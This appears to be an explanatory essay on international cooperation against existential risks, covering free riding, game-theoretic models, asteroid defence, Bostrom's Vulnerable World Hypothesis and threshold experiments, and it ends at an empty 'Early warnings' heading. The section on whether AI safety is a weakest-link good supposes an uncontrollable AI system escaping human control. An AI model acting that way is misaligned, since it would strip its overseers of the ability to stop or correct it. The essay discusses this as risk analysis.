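# Can humanity act together against threats to its survival?

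## Why is it hard to cooperate even when everyone's survival is at stake?

An existential threat, or existential risk, is a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects (Bostrom, 2013, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*). Besides extinction, *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) includes an unrecoverable worldwide collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia. The usual candidates for existential threats are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and, less certainly, climate change.

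Global catastrophic risk is a wider class that includes any danger that could do serious damage worldwide, even if humanity would survive it. Rosenberg (2024), in *Does Homo Sapiens Need a Recipe for Survival?*, cites an estimate that the Black Death, for example, killed 40 per cent of Europeans between 1347 and 1352, yet Europe's cities had regained their earlier populations by the sixteenth century. According to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Derek Parfit held that killing the final one per cent of humanity would be far worse than killing the other 99 per cent, because it would also destroy everything that might have come afterwards.

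### The pessimist's argument

Most of these dangers cross borders, and governments have a poor reputation for solving problems that cross borders. A pessimist can put the case in three steps:

1. Averting existential threats requires global cooperation.
2. Humanity cooperates badly on global problems.
3. So humanity will probably fail to avert them.

Rosenberg, a philosopher at Duke University, reasons much like this about climate change, though he does not expect it to end the species. He thinks that game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives little hope of an enforced international agreement. The only way out he sees is an energy source so cheap that its owner would not mind everyone else using it for free, and he doubts that fusion power will arrive in time. A looser fatalism also appears in foreign-policy debate. The Lowy Institute's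 *Existential risk is a whole-of-society challenge* describes it as a resigned acceptance of how things are in a world without a government, and proposes steps in response that one country can take alone, such as a national risk assessment.

Rosenberg's exception weakens the claim that survival requires global cooperation, because a good enough invention could replace a treaty. How far the claim holds depends on how each threat works, and above all on how many countries have to act. The claim that humanity cooperates badly is based on climate change and Covid-19. The recovery of the ozone layer and the eradication of smallpox are evidence against it, and the absence of nuclear war could be evidence either way, depending on how much of it was luck. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that people will respond to a threat to their existence much as they responded to lesser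 problems. That assumption can be tested against experiments with groups that face a catastrophe threshold (the level of joint effort below which disaster follows), the history of rivals under a shared danger, and the conduct of AI companies and governments after the incidents of 2026.

Pessimists and optimists disagree partly because "feasible" has several meanings. It can mean that cooperation is possible in principle, because nothing about people or states rules it out. It can also mean that cooperation is likely under present politics, or that governments could achieve it in the time available. A pessimist can accept the first claim and still doubt the other two. An optimist who cites a successful treaty shows that cooperation can happen, but still has to show that negotiators would finish before the danger arrives.

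### Public goods and free riding

A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to. The most common kind concerns public goods, which nobody can be prevented from using and which one person can use without leaving less for others. Street lighting and national defence are the textbook examples. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh argues in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that human survival is also a public good. If one country pays for safer laboratories or better disease surveillance, every country is safer, so each government can hope that another will pay.

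Free riding means enjoying a public good without contributing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* sets out the reasoning. If others produce the good, I will have it without contributing, and if they don't, my contribution will be too small to produce it. Either way, I do better by keeping my money. When everyone reasons like this, nobody produces the good. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, comes close to this outcome. According to the Lowy Institute, it had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

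Cooperation is even harder in large groups. David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, since each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson developed this point into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), challenging the common assumption that groups with a shared interest will pursue it. Olson (2008) repeats the arithmetic in *collective action*, an entry in an economics dictionary. In a group of ten identical members, one who acts for the group bears the whole cost but receives a tenth of the benefit, so acting alone is worthwhile for that member only if the total benefit exceeds ten times the cost. In a group of a million, the member's share is a millionth. The incentive shrinks as the group grows and disappears in very large groups, which Olson called "latent".

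He allowed two exceptions. Small groups can cooperate because each member's conduct visibly affects the others, so they bargain. Large groups can cooperate if they have "selective incentives", rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed, such as a trade union's rule that workers must join to be employed. The prospects for cooperating on survival therefore depend heavily on whether the group consists of people or states. Among eight billion people, almost no one's conduct visibly affects the rest. But there are only about two hundred states, and those with large nuclear arsenals or leading AI companies are few enough to bargain with one another directly.

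Olson also found that the member with the most at stake tends to provide the good for everyone, a pattern he called the "exploitation of the great by the small" and saw in military alliances. This is unfair, but it can get the good produced. A large power might fund vaccine research because its own share of the benefit justifies the expense. The pattern helps less when the good consists of restraint, because no country can abstain from building a weapon on another's behalf. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also points out that contributors cannot punish free riders by ceasing to contribute without harming themselves.

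Later research has softened Olson's conclusion. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share natural resources and found that many avoid ruin without state regulation or private ownership. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they succeed when members have reliable information, care about the resource, value a reputation for returning favours, can talk to one another, can monitor and punish cheats, and have leaders and past successes to build on. Small, close-knit groups meet these conditions most easily. Ostrom thought global solutions were possible but would probably work well only if they built on national, regional and local efforts. Reliable information is especially hard to get about a danger that has never struck.

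### Two games

Cooperation can fail for different reasons, as two simple games illustrate. In both, two countries each decide whether to hold back from a dangerous technology or go ahead with it. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to country A, and the second is its value to country B. The numbers are only illustrative.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
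|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets 2 by going ahead and 1 by holding back. Going ahead is better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both go ahead and get 2 each. If both had held back, they would have got 3 each.

**Coordination game**

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
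|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A goes ahead** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the 3 and the 4 have swapped, because each country prefers joint restraint to getting ahead alone. Each now wants to hold back if it is confident the other will. The danger is mistrust, since a country that holds back alone still gets the worst result.

Assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the other side will cooperate, solves the coordination game but not the prisoner's dilemma. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. In the coordination game, A expects 3p + 1 from holding back and p + 2 from going ahead, so it holds back once p exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 2p + 1 from holding back and 2p + 2 from going ahead, so going ahead is always better by one point, even when A is certain that B will hold back. Inspections and hotlines can raise p, but to escape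 a prisoner's dilemma the parties have to change the payoffs, through penalties, side payments or the prospect of future dealings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a free rider problem need not be a prisoner's dilemma, because a party may find it worth contributing when hardly anyone else does. People also differ from the players in game theory. Many feel some shame at free riding, which encourages them to contribute. But many also hate being the "sucker" who contributes while others free ride, which can stop them from contributing even when it would benefit them.

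### No authority above states

Within a country, the government changes the payoffs. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that self-interested people would accept a ruler strong enough to punish them, because each of them would be worse off if nobody kept the peace. Citizens who would never donate money for an army pay for one through their taxes. No comparable authority can tax or fine states. Scholars of international relations call this anarchy, meaning the lack of a higher power rather than disorder. Olson explained that anarchy is rare inside countries because conquerors impose order so that they have more to tax. Nobody has conquered the world, and few people would want anyone to. A treaty between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that its members must find it in their own interest to stay.

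The three main schools of international relations disagree about whether states' interests can change, and the essay *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* applies each school's view to existential threats. Realists think states will always pursue security and power. Because states cannot be sure of one another's intentions, they worry that others will cheat or gain more than they do, so a disarmament deal that benefits both sides may still fail if one benefits more. Liberals also take self-interest as given but think it leaves more room for cooperation. States deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish cheating later or link one issue to another, for example by threatening tariffs on a country that breaks an arms agreement. Constructivists think national interests are themselves products of shared ideas, and so can change. Great powers once regarded colonies as vital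 and few now do, and a taboo against chemical weapons preceded the treaty that bans them.

The liberal remedy, repeated interaction, only partly fits existential threats. Repetition deters cheating because there will be another round, but no round follows a breach that causes extinction. Repetition can still deter cheating in the many earlier steps, such as inspections and tests, provided that a cheater cannot go straight from a small breach to a fatal one. The constructivist remedy, shared norms, does not depend on future rounds, but norms often take decades to form, which matters if cooperation counts as feasible only when it can be achieved in time.

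### Why existential threats are harder

Societies usually learn to manage shared problems by first managing them badly. Ord stresses that existential risks demand foresight because they allow no second chance. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) contrasts rare catastrophes with the "tragedy of the commons", in which users with free access to a common resource ruin it. People can learn from experience to prevent that tragedy, but rare catastrophes offer no such lessons. Wiener attributes their neglect to three mechanisms. Under the unavailability heuristic, people tend to overlook what nobody can remember happening. Under mass numbing, their concern fails to grow with the number of possible victims. Underdeterrence arises because penalties mean little when an act could also destroy whoever would impose them. He concludes that experts worry about such risks more than the public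 does, whereas the public usually worries more about familiar dangers. The Cold War is a partial exception, since nuclear war alarmed people "from the elite to the grass roots", as *The Precipice* puts it, but Hiroshima had shown them what to fear.

The odds of catastrophe are also low or disputed. Insurers know from long records that about one house in 300 catches fire each year, but there is no such record for human extinction. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. For AI alone, the Australian Treasury lecture cites estimates from zero to 20 per cent or more. Expert warnings may not resolve this uncertainty. *Cassandra's Curse* (2022) models a game in which an expert who cares about everyone's welfare advises parties who are jointly causing harm. If there are many parties or the damage is mild, they ignore the advice and act on their prior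 beliefs. This is probably because each party counts only its own share of the damage and suspects the expert of exaggerating to make it do more.

Most of the people who would gain from humanity's survival do not exist yet, so they cannot vote, bargain or sue. Ord holds that existential risks call for coordination between generations as well as between countries, beyond anything achieved so far. But the living may lose nothing by passing a danger on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes climate change as a free rider problem between countries but "worse than that" between generations, because those who cause the harm would not have been better off by abstaining.

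How much disregard for future generations matters depends on how soon the danger could strike. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without considering future generations. The Australian Treasury lecture reports similar results from the economist Charles Jones, whose model can justify spending 1 per cent of GDP a year on AI risk even if future people count for nothing. If the risk estimates are roughly right, people now alive have enough reason to pay for prevention, so its neglect must come mainly from free riding, politics and disbelief.

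### Nobody gains from extinction

In one respect, countries should find it easier to cooperate against existential threats than against climate change, because nobody gains from extinction. Cutting carbon emissions hurts coal companies and oil exporters, and some cold countries may even hope to profit from a little warming. Extinction also removes the realist's worry that cooperation will help a country's rivals more than itself, since no country would be left to compete.

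This can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each country wants to hold back if the other does. In the example above, suppose that unless both countries hold back, a disaster worth zero to everyone follows with probability q. Joint restraint still brings each country 3. Going ahead alone brings 4 only if the disaster does not happen, so its expected value is 4(1 − q), which falls below 3 once q exceeds one quarter. Above that point, assurance can work, because each country holds back if its confidence that the other will do so exceeds (1 − q)/3q. The confidence required falls as the danger rises, from 78 per cent at a 30 per cent risk of disaster to one third at a 50 per cent risk. Different payoffs would change these figures, but the required confidence would still fall as the risk rose. Unless disaster is certain, however, a country that is sure its rival will go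 ahead still does better by going ahead too.

A shared threat changes governments' incentives only if they believe it is serious, and they may disagree about that. If one government puts the risk at 5 per cent and its rival puts it at 40, the first is still tempted to go ahead alone, and the second knows this. Some people might also welcome or gain from an existential catastrophe. A few apocalyptic groups have wanted mass death, and a permanent dystopia, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, could greatly benefit the people who ran it.

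## How many countries must cooperate, and how closely, for each kind of threat?

The number of countries needed to avert an existential threat depends on how their separate efforts combine. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Some other threats do require global cooperation, which the pessimist's argument treats as a general requirement.

### Three ways to combine effort

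Economists had usually assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that two other rules also matter in practice. Some goods depend on the largest contribution, because one success is enough for everybody. Others depend on the smallest, as a chain depends on its weakest link. Suppose five countries contribute 10, 6, 4, 2 and 0 units of effort, and X is the protection that all five enjoy.

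| Type of good | Formula | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | X = max(10, 6, 4, 2, 0) | 10 |
| Aggregate-effort | X = 10 + 6 + 4 + 2 + 0 | 22 |
| Weakest-link | X = min(10, 6, 4, 2, 0) | 0 |

If the good is best-shot, the four smaller contributors could stop work without making anyone less safe. If it is aggregate-effort and 20 of the 22 units are enough to avert disaster, the three largest contributors can supply them without the other two. If it is weakest-link, doubling the first country's effort would achieve nothing, but any contribution from the fifth would protect everyone a little. Most real goods are less extreme. *Transnational Public Goods*, a 2001 paper, studies "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods and finds that suitable institutions increase cooperation on both.

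Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary contributions fall furthest short for best-shot goods and least short for weakest-link goods. Suppose an asteroid defence, a best-shot good, costs 10 and is worth 12 to each of five countries. Each would gain 2 by building it alone but 12 if another country built it, so each may wait for the others. If the defence is worth only 8 to each, no country will build it alone, even though it would bring the five a total benefit of 40 for a cost of 10.

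With a weakest-link good, no country can free-ride on the others. Suppose each unit of effort costs a country 1, and each unit of protection is worth 2 to it. If the other four countries provide 4 units each, the fifth gains 4 by matching them and only 3 by providing one unit more or one unit less. This is a coordination game, so assurance that the others will contribute can solve it. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people are often so unselfish in disasters, when a community may survive only if each member does his duty. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had players contribute in turn and found, as predicted, the least free riding on weakest-link goods and the most on best-shot goods.

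Weakest-link goods are this easy only while every member wants the good and can afford its share. If a country is too poor, the others can pay. If the five countries pooled their 22 units and shared them equally, each would provide 4.4, so all would have 4.4 units of protection instead of none. But money may not help if a country is unwilling.

In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett treats "mutual restraint", in which states agree on what they ought not to do, as a separate category. Mathematically it resembles a weakest-link good, since one country that doesn't hold back can spoil the result. Barrett separates the two because they call for different remedies. According to his summary table, which the research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, restraint needs no financing, but agreements to secure it are hard to enforce.

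### The response determines the type

Barrett classes asteroid defence as a best-shot good, which one country's effort can provide, and cuts in greenhouse gases as aggregate-effort, which depends on the combined effort of all countries. He classes the non-use of nuclear weapons as mutual restraint, and disease eradication as weakest-link, which means it succeeds only if every country does its part. Smallpox, for instance, had to disappear from every country before any could safely stop vaccinating. Protection against engineered pathogens is also weakest-link. Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish* argues that biological weapons research in a single country could endanger everyone, so every country would have to outlaw it.

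But the same threat can call for different types of good, depending on how governments respond. Barrett's table lists preventing new diseases from emerging as a weakest-link good. It lists suppressing an outbreak at its source as best-shot, along with knowledge, which would include the design of a vaccine. Climate change also has best-shot responses. One is geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight), and another would be the energy source Rosenberg hopes for, cheap enough to give away.

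Governments can therefore sometimes replace a response that needs many countries with one that needs few. But a country that can cool the planet by itself, for example, could do so against everyone else's wishes.

### Planetary defence

In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Science News Explores' *NASA's DART spacecraft changed 2 asteroids' orbit around the sun* reports that the mission's leaders hoped to shorten Dimorphos' orbit of nearly 12 hours by 73 seconds, but the crash shortened it by 33 minutes. Much of the push came from debris flying off the asteroid in the opposite direction. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) estimates that Dimorphos received between 2.2 and 4.9 times the spacecraft's momentum, depending on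 the asteroid's density.

The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft has since photographed the crater and will help determine the asteroid's mass, which should narrow that range. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) puts Germany's contribution at about 130 million euros, or 37 per cent of the funding. That implies a total of about 350 million euros, which a single rich country could easily afford.

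DART did not show that anyone could stop an asteroid large enough to end civilisation. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide, roughly the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, would have about 300,000 times the mass of Dimorphos at the same density. The crash slowed the pair's motion around the Sun by only a little more than 10 micrometres per second, according to Science News' *NASA's DART spacecraft changed an asteroid's orbit around the sun*. Over ten years, that change would shift their position by a matter of kilometres, whereas the Earth is more than 12,000 kilometres wide. To deflect a large asteroid, engineers would need a far stronger push, much more warning or both.

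Warning depends on more countries than deflection does. In December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. The estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 rose to 3.1 per cent. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026) says that it could have devastated a city. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first threat notice. Observatories around the world tracked the asteroid, and in February 2025 astronomers ruled out an impact with the Earth. They could not rule out a collision with the Moon until February 2026, when observations by the James Webb Space Telescope showed that the asteroid would miss it by 21,200 kilometres, according to NASA (2026).

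Sharing observations required little of the participants. Deciding whether to launch a spacecraft would have been harder, but the danger passed before any government had to do so. According to Barrett's table, countries often have to agree on what to do and who should pay, even for best-shot goods. A country in an asteroid's path may lack suitable rockets and need help from countries that are not in danger.

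If a spacecraft pushed an asteroid too weakly, it might move the point of impact from one country to another that had been safe. The second country could reasonably demand a say beforehand, and the country launching the spacecraft might want a promise that nobody would blame it. These disputes matter less for an asteroid that could kill everyone, because no country is safe if nobody acts.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

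Universal restraint is harder to achieve than a best-shot good because a single failure can ruin it. Suppose each of 200 countries has a 1 per cent chance of building a working asteroid defence. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. If instead each has a 99 per cent chance of holding back from a fatal technology, the probability that all of them do is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. For nine countries, the number with nuclear weapons, it is 91 per cent. Real countries influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the chance of universal restraint depends on the number of countries that have to hold back.

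In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if almost anyone could cause mass destruction. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey partly because they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If anyone could have built a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, Bostrom argues, governments could not have kept the method secret or confiscated the materials in time to save many cities.

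His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing acts that nearly everyone opposes, and no institution can reliably solve the most serious coordination problems between states. People and states also have varied motives, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He sets the threshold for devastation below existential catastrophe, at the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

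Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

- In Type 1, mass destruction becomes so easy that individuals or small groups can cause it.
- In Type 2a, a few powerful actors have an incentive to cause it, as two nuclear powers would if whichever struck first could escape retaliation.
- In Type 2b, very many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming.
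- In Type 0, a technology carries a hidden danger that its users discover too late.

Even perfect cooperation would not help against a Type 0 threat, because everyone would mistakenly agree to go ahead. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked one source of energy. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in that calculation and not in the earlier one that had ruled out a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere.

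Type 1 threats require the most restraint. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a Type 1 weapon whatever the punishment, which would mean over 8,000 people today. In Type 2b, a government can fine polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who evade the rules, but far more people are tempted to cause harm. Bostrom suspects that half the world's population would take a harmful action for a gain of less than 1 per cent of their income.

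He considers four remedies. He rejects the first, giving up technological development altogether, as unrealistic and ruinous, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The second, changing people's motives, would be most useful in Type 2a, where it might be enough for a few states to become more peaceful. It would do little about Type 1, where he estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

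That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene before a crime. He calculates that at $140 per person a year it would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Global governance would mean institutions able to force states to cooperate when a failure could devastate civilisation. He adds that one superpower strong enough to impose restraint on the rest would be sufficient for the purposes of the hypothesis. Only that country would then have to cooperate willingly, because it could coerce the others.

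Either remedy could itself cause a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, no rival state would remain to show a better way. The result might be the permanent dystopia that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom therefore leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers. He also worries about timing, because negotiating a treaty or building a surveillance system takes years, while a black ball might come with only days of warning. Building the system in advance and leaving it mostly idle would save time, but any future despot could then use it to control the population.

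How far these dangers are worth risking depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, which is hard to judge. No number of harmless inventions could refute it, since the next one might be a black ball. Bostrom calls its truth an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer narrow measures where they would work. For example, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. That would protect against some engineered pathogens without monitoring the whole population.

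### Is AI safety a weakest-link good?

*Cooperate or perish* warns that artificial intelligence, like biotechnology and nanotechnology, may create weakest-link risks. If one uncontrollable system could cause a global catastrophe, the least careful developer would determine everyone's safety, however careful the others were, just as the country contributing nothing does in the example above.

The weakest-link argument assumes that one failure would be enough to cause catastrophe. If other AI systems could contain a dangerous one, or if people could shut it down before the damage spread, safety would depend partly on the best defence and would be closer to a best-shot good. Nobody can be sure in advance which description is right. The faster a system could escape control and the harder it would be to stop, the stronger the weakest-link argument becomes.

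AI Impacts divides the problem in two. Working out how to make very capable AI safe is a best-shot good, because one group could find a method that everyone else could use. Avoiding a race in which developers neglect safety requires mutual restraint. The division is useful, but a safe method protects people only if developers adopt it. If the method is slow or expensive, they may be tempted to skip it, and adoption becomes a weakest-link good.

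Even so, a weakest-link good requires the cooperation only of those who could undermine it, which may not include every country. At present, only a few companies have the chips and expertise to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). *Cooperate or perish* itself calls for "every major player" to take part, not every state. In Bostrom's terms, AI now looks more like Type 2a than Type 1. A few governments could negotiate restraint directly, though each may see a powerful reason to get ahead.

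This reply is convincing for now, but may not stay so. Bostrom notes that a dangerous technology may at first need specialised equipment and later become easy enough for an average person to use. If the cost of building a given AI system keeps falling, or if developers release powerful models for anyone to download, many more people will be able to make cooperation fail. An agreement among today's leaders could gain time, but it would have to expand or be replaced by other defences as the technology spread.

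### Breadth and depth

The difficulty of cooperation depends on both how many countries must take part and how much each must commit. In Vision of Earth's *The cooperation possibility frontier*, Ben Harack proposes a chart with two axes. Breadth is the share of actors that have to cooperate, and depth is how much each must give up in money, independence and effort. Asteroid defence needs little of either. Protecting the ozone layer required almost every country to cooperate, but each had to give up little. Preventing war between great powers takes fewer countries but much deeper commitments. A world government would require a great deal of both breadth and depth.

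Harack draws a frontier across the chart between the problems that countries might be able to solve and those beyond their reach. He thinks it has moved outwards since the middle of the twentieth century but may not keep moving. The frontier is his own estimate, and he leaves open whether the same one applies to every subject. Still, it explains why a problem involving only a few countries can be harder to solve than one involving nearly all of them. Two rivals may find it easier to join a worldwide ban on a chemical they can replace than to let each other's inspectors into their weapons factories.

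The table applies Harack's two measures to the main threats. Of these, his chart includes only asteroid defence and great-power war. The depth ratings for the others are rough judgements of how much each country would have to give up.

| Threat and response | Type of good | Actors needed | Depth of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflecting an asteroid | Best-shot | One country with suitable rockets | Shallow: agreeing who decides and who pays |
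| Cutting greenhouse gases | Aggregate-effort | Enough large emitters to reach the necessary total | Moderate to deep: costly changes to energy and industry |
| Eradicating a disease | Weakest-link | Every country where it could spread | Moderate: vaccination, monitoring and aid to poorer countries |
| Preventing engineered pathogens | Weakest-link, through restraint | Every country, and every laboratory or group able to make them | Deep: control of research and access to laboratories |
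| Avoiding nuclear war | Weakest-link, through restraint | The nine nuclear-armed states | Deep: limits on weapons that states regard as vital to their security |
| Discovering how to make advanced AI safe | Best-shot | One capable research group | Shallow: sharing the method |
| Holding back from unsafe AI | Weakest-link, through restraint | The few frontier developers and their governments now, and many more if costs fall | Deep: outside checks on valuable and secret work |

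## Does the prospect of catastrophe make groups cooperate?

In theory, a grave enough shared danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Since 2008, researchers have tested this idea in experiments where groups can lose real money if their members don't contribute enough to reach a threshold. Each member would rather let the others pay. Fear of the loss works well to make groups cooperate when the players know exactly where the threshold is, but it mostly fails when they know only roughly.

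### The collective-risk game

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game that many later experiments adapt. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund without talking to the others. Contributions are not refunded. If the fund holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep their remaining money. If it holds less, each player has a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it all, depending on the version.

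A player who pays a fair share of €2 a round ends with €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps on average €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. Saving the group therefore leaves players much better off at the highest risk, no better or worse off at the middle one, and worse off at the lowest.

When the risk of loss was 90 per cent, half of the ten groups reached the target. The others narrowly missed it, a bad result because they had contributed nearly the full amount and still faced the loss. Groups generally failed when the risk was 50 or 10 per cent. Failing at 10 per cent was reasonable, since players did better by gambling. But the failures at 90 per cent need explaining, because success was worth five times as much to each player as doing nothing.

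Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, attributes the failures mainly to the ban on communication. He shows that a treaty could have solved the problem. Suppose six countries play the 90 per cent version in a single round and agree to pay €20 each. If one withdraws, the other five can cut their combined payment to €84, keeping €23.20 each, and leave the deserter to supply the missing €36. The deserter would then keep €4, which is no more than it could expect after a failure, instead of the €20 it keeps by staying in. No country gains by leaving, so the treaty is self-enforcing.

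The ban on talking cannot be the whole explanation, however. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018) repeated the 90 per cent game at a public fair in Barcelona, with players aged 11 to 73, and every group reached the target. Players paid more than the fair share in the early rounds and less once the target was safe. They also knew that success would pay for planting trees in a nearby park, which may have encouraged them. The success of half of ten student groups is therefore weak evidence of how often people in general would succeed.

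### A known threshold and an uncertain one

In the original game, everyone knew that the target was €120. With real dangers, people seldom know the target so exactly. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know it, using 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten.

Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1.00 each, and contribute them to a joint project. Each chip contributed earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, every player suffered a large loss. The cheap chips represented ordinary cuts in emissions and the expensive ones represented removing carbon dioxide from the air, although the instructions never mentioned the climate. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution,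 but neither was binding. After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for money.

Ten groups played each of four versions. The threshold was 150 chips in two of them. In the other two, a computerised spinning wheel picked it after the players had contributed, with every number from 100 to 200 equally likely. The loss was either €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20. The table gives the average group totals in chips.

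| Threshold | Loss | Proposed | Pledged | Contributed | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When groups knew the threshold, 18 of 20 avoided the loss, and in each of the two that failed, a single player had contributed far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups failed. Four of them had contributed enough to have a chance of between 7 and 20 per cent. The other 16 contributed less than 100 chips, the lowest possible threshold, so they had no chance.

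Players who did not know the threshold proposed and pledged more than those who did, then gave about half as much. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players contributed at least what they had pledged. When it was uncertain, 82 per cent fell short of their pledges in one version and 75 per cent in the other. Many said afterwards that they had chosen their proposals to encourage others to contribute. The players' guesses at the threshold averaged close to 150, so they had not misunderstood the odds, and cautious players gave no more than bold ones.

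### Why a vague threshold brings back free riding

The players' incentives explain the collapse. Suppose the threshold is exactly 150 chips and all ten players contribute 15. A player who drops to 10 while the others still contribute 15 saves €5. But the group then has only 145 chips, so that player loses €15.25: €15 to the catastrophe and €0.25 in returns on the five missing chips. A player who trusts the others to contribute 15 therefore has no reason to drop to 10.

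Now suppose that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to every player. Every player also gets the usual €0.05, so an expensive chip that costs €1.00 returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2.00 to the group as a whole. The buyer loses money on a chip that benefits the group, so the players are in a prisoner's dilemma again. If they all bought every chip they could, each would end up €14 better off than if nobody bought any.

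Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. The threshold for catastrophe is still 150 chips, and even the smallest possible loss, €10, is twice what a player saves by dropping from 15 chips to 10.

How much uncertainty can cooperation survive? If X is the loss, R the width of the range in which the threshold may lie, b the buyer's return on a chip and c its price, another chip pays for itself when X/R + b is at least c. Rearranging gives

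R ≤ X / (c − b) = 15 / (1.00 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips.

Players should therefore be able to coordinate if the range is narrower than about 16 chips, and free riding should prevail if it is wider. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction by adding three narrower ranges, played by 300 more students, to two of the earlier versions.

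| Threshold | Buyer's return on a €1.00 chip within the range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | (no range) | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the threshold was between 145 and 155 chips, the six groups that were not certain to avoid catastrophe still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of doing so. Cooperation collapsed when the range widened by ten chips, to between 140 and 160. The most generous group then contributed 139 chips, one fewer than the lowest possible threshold. People were slightly less selfish than the theory assumes, since purely selfish players would have contributed nothing, but contributions don't help to avoid catastrophe unless the total reaches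 the threshold.

### Early warnings

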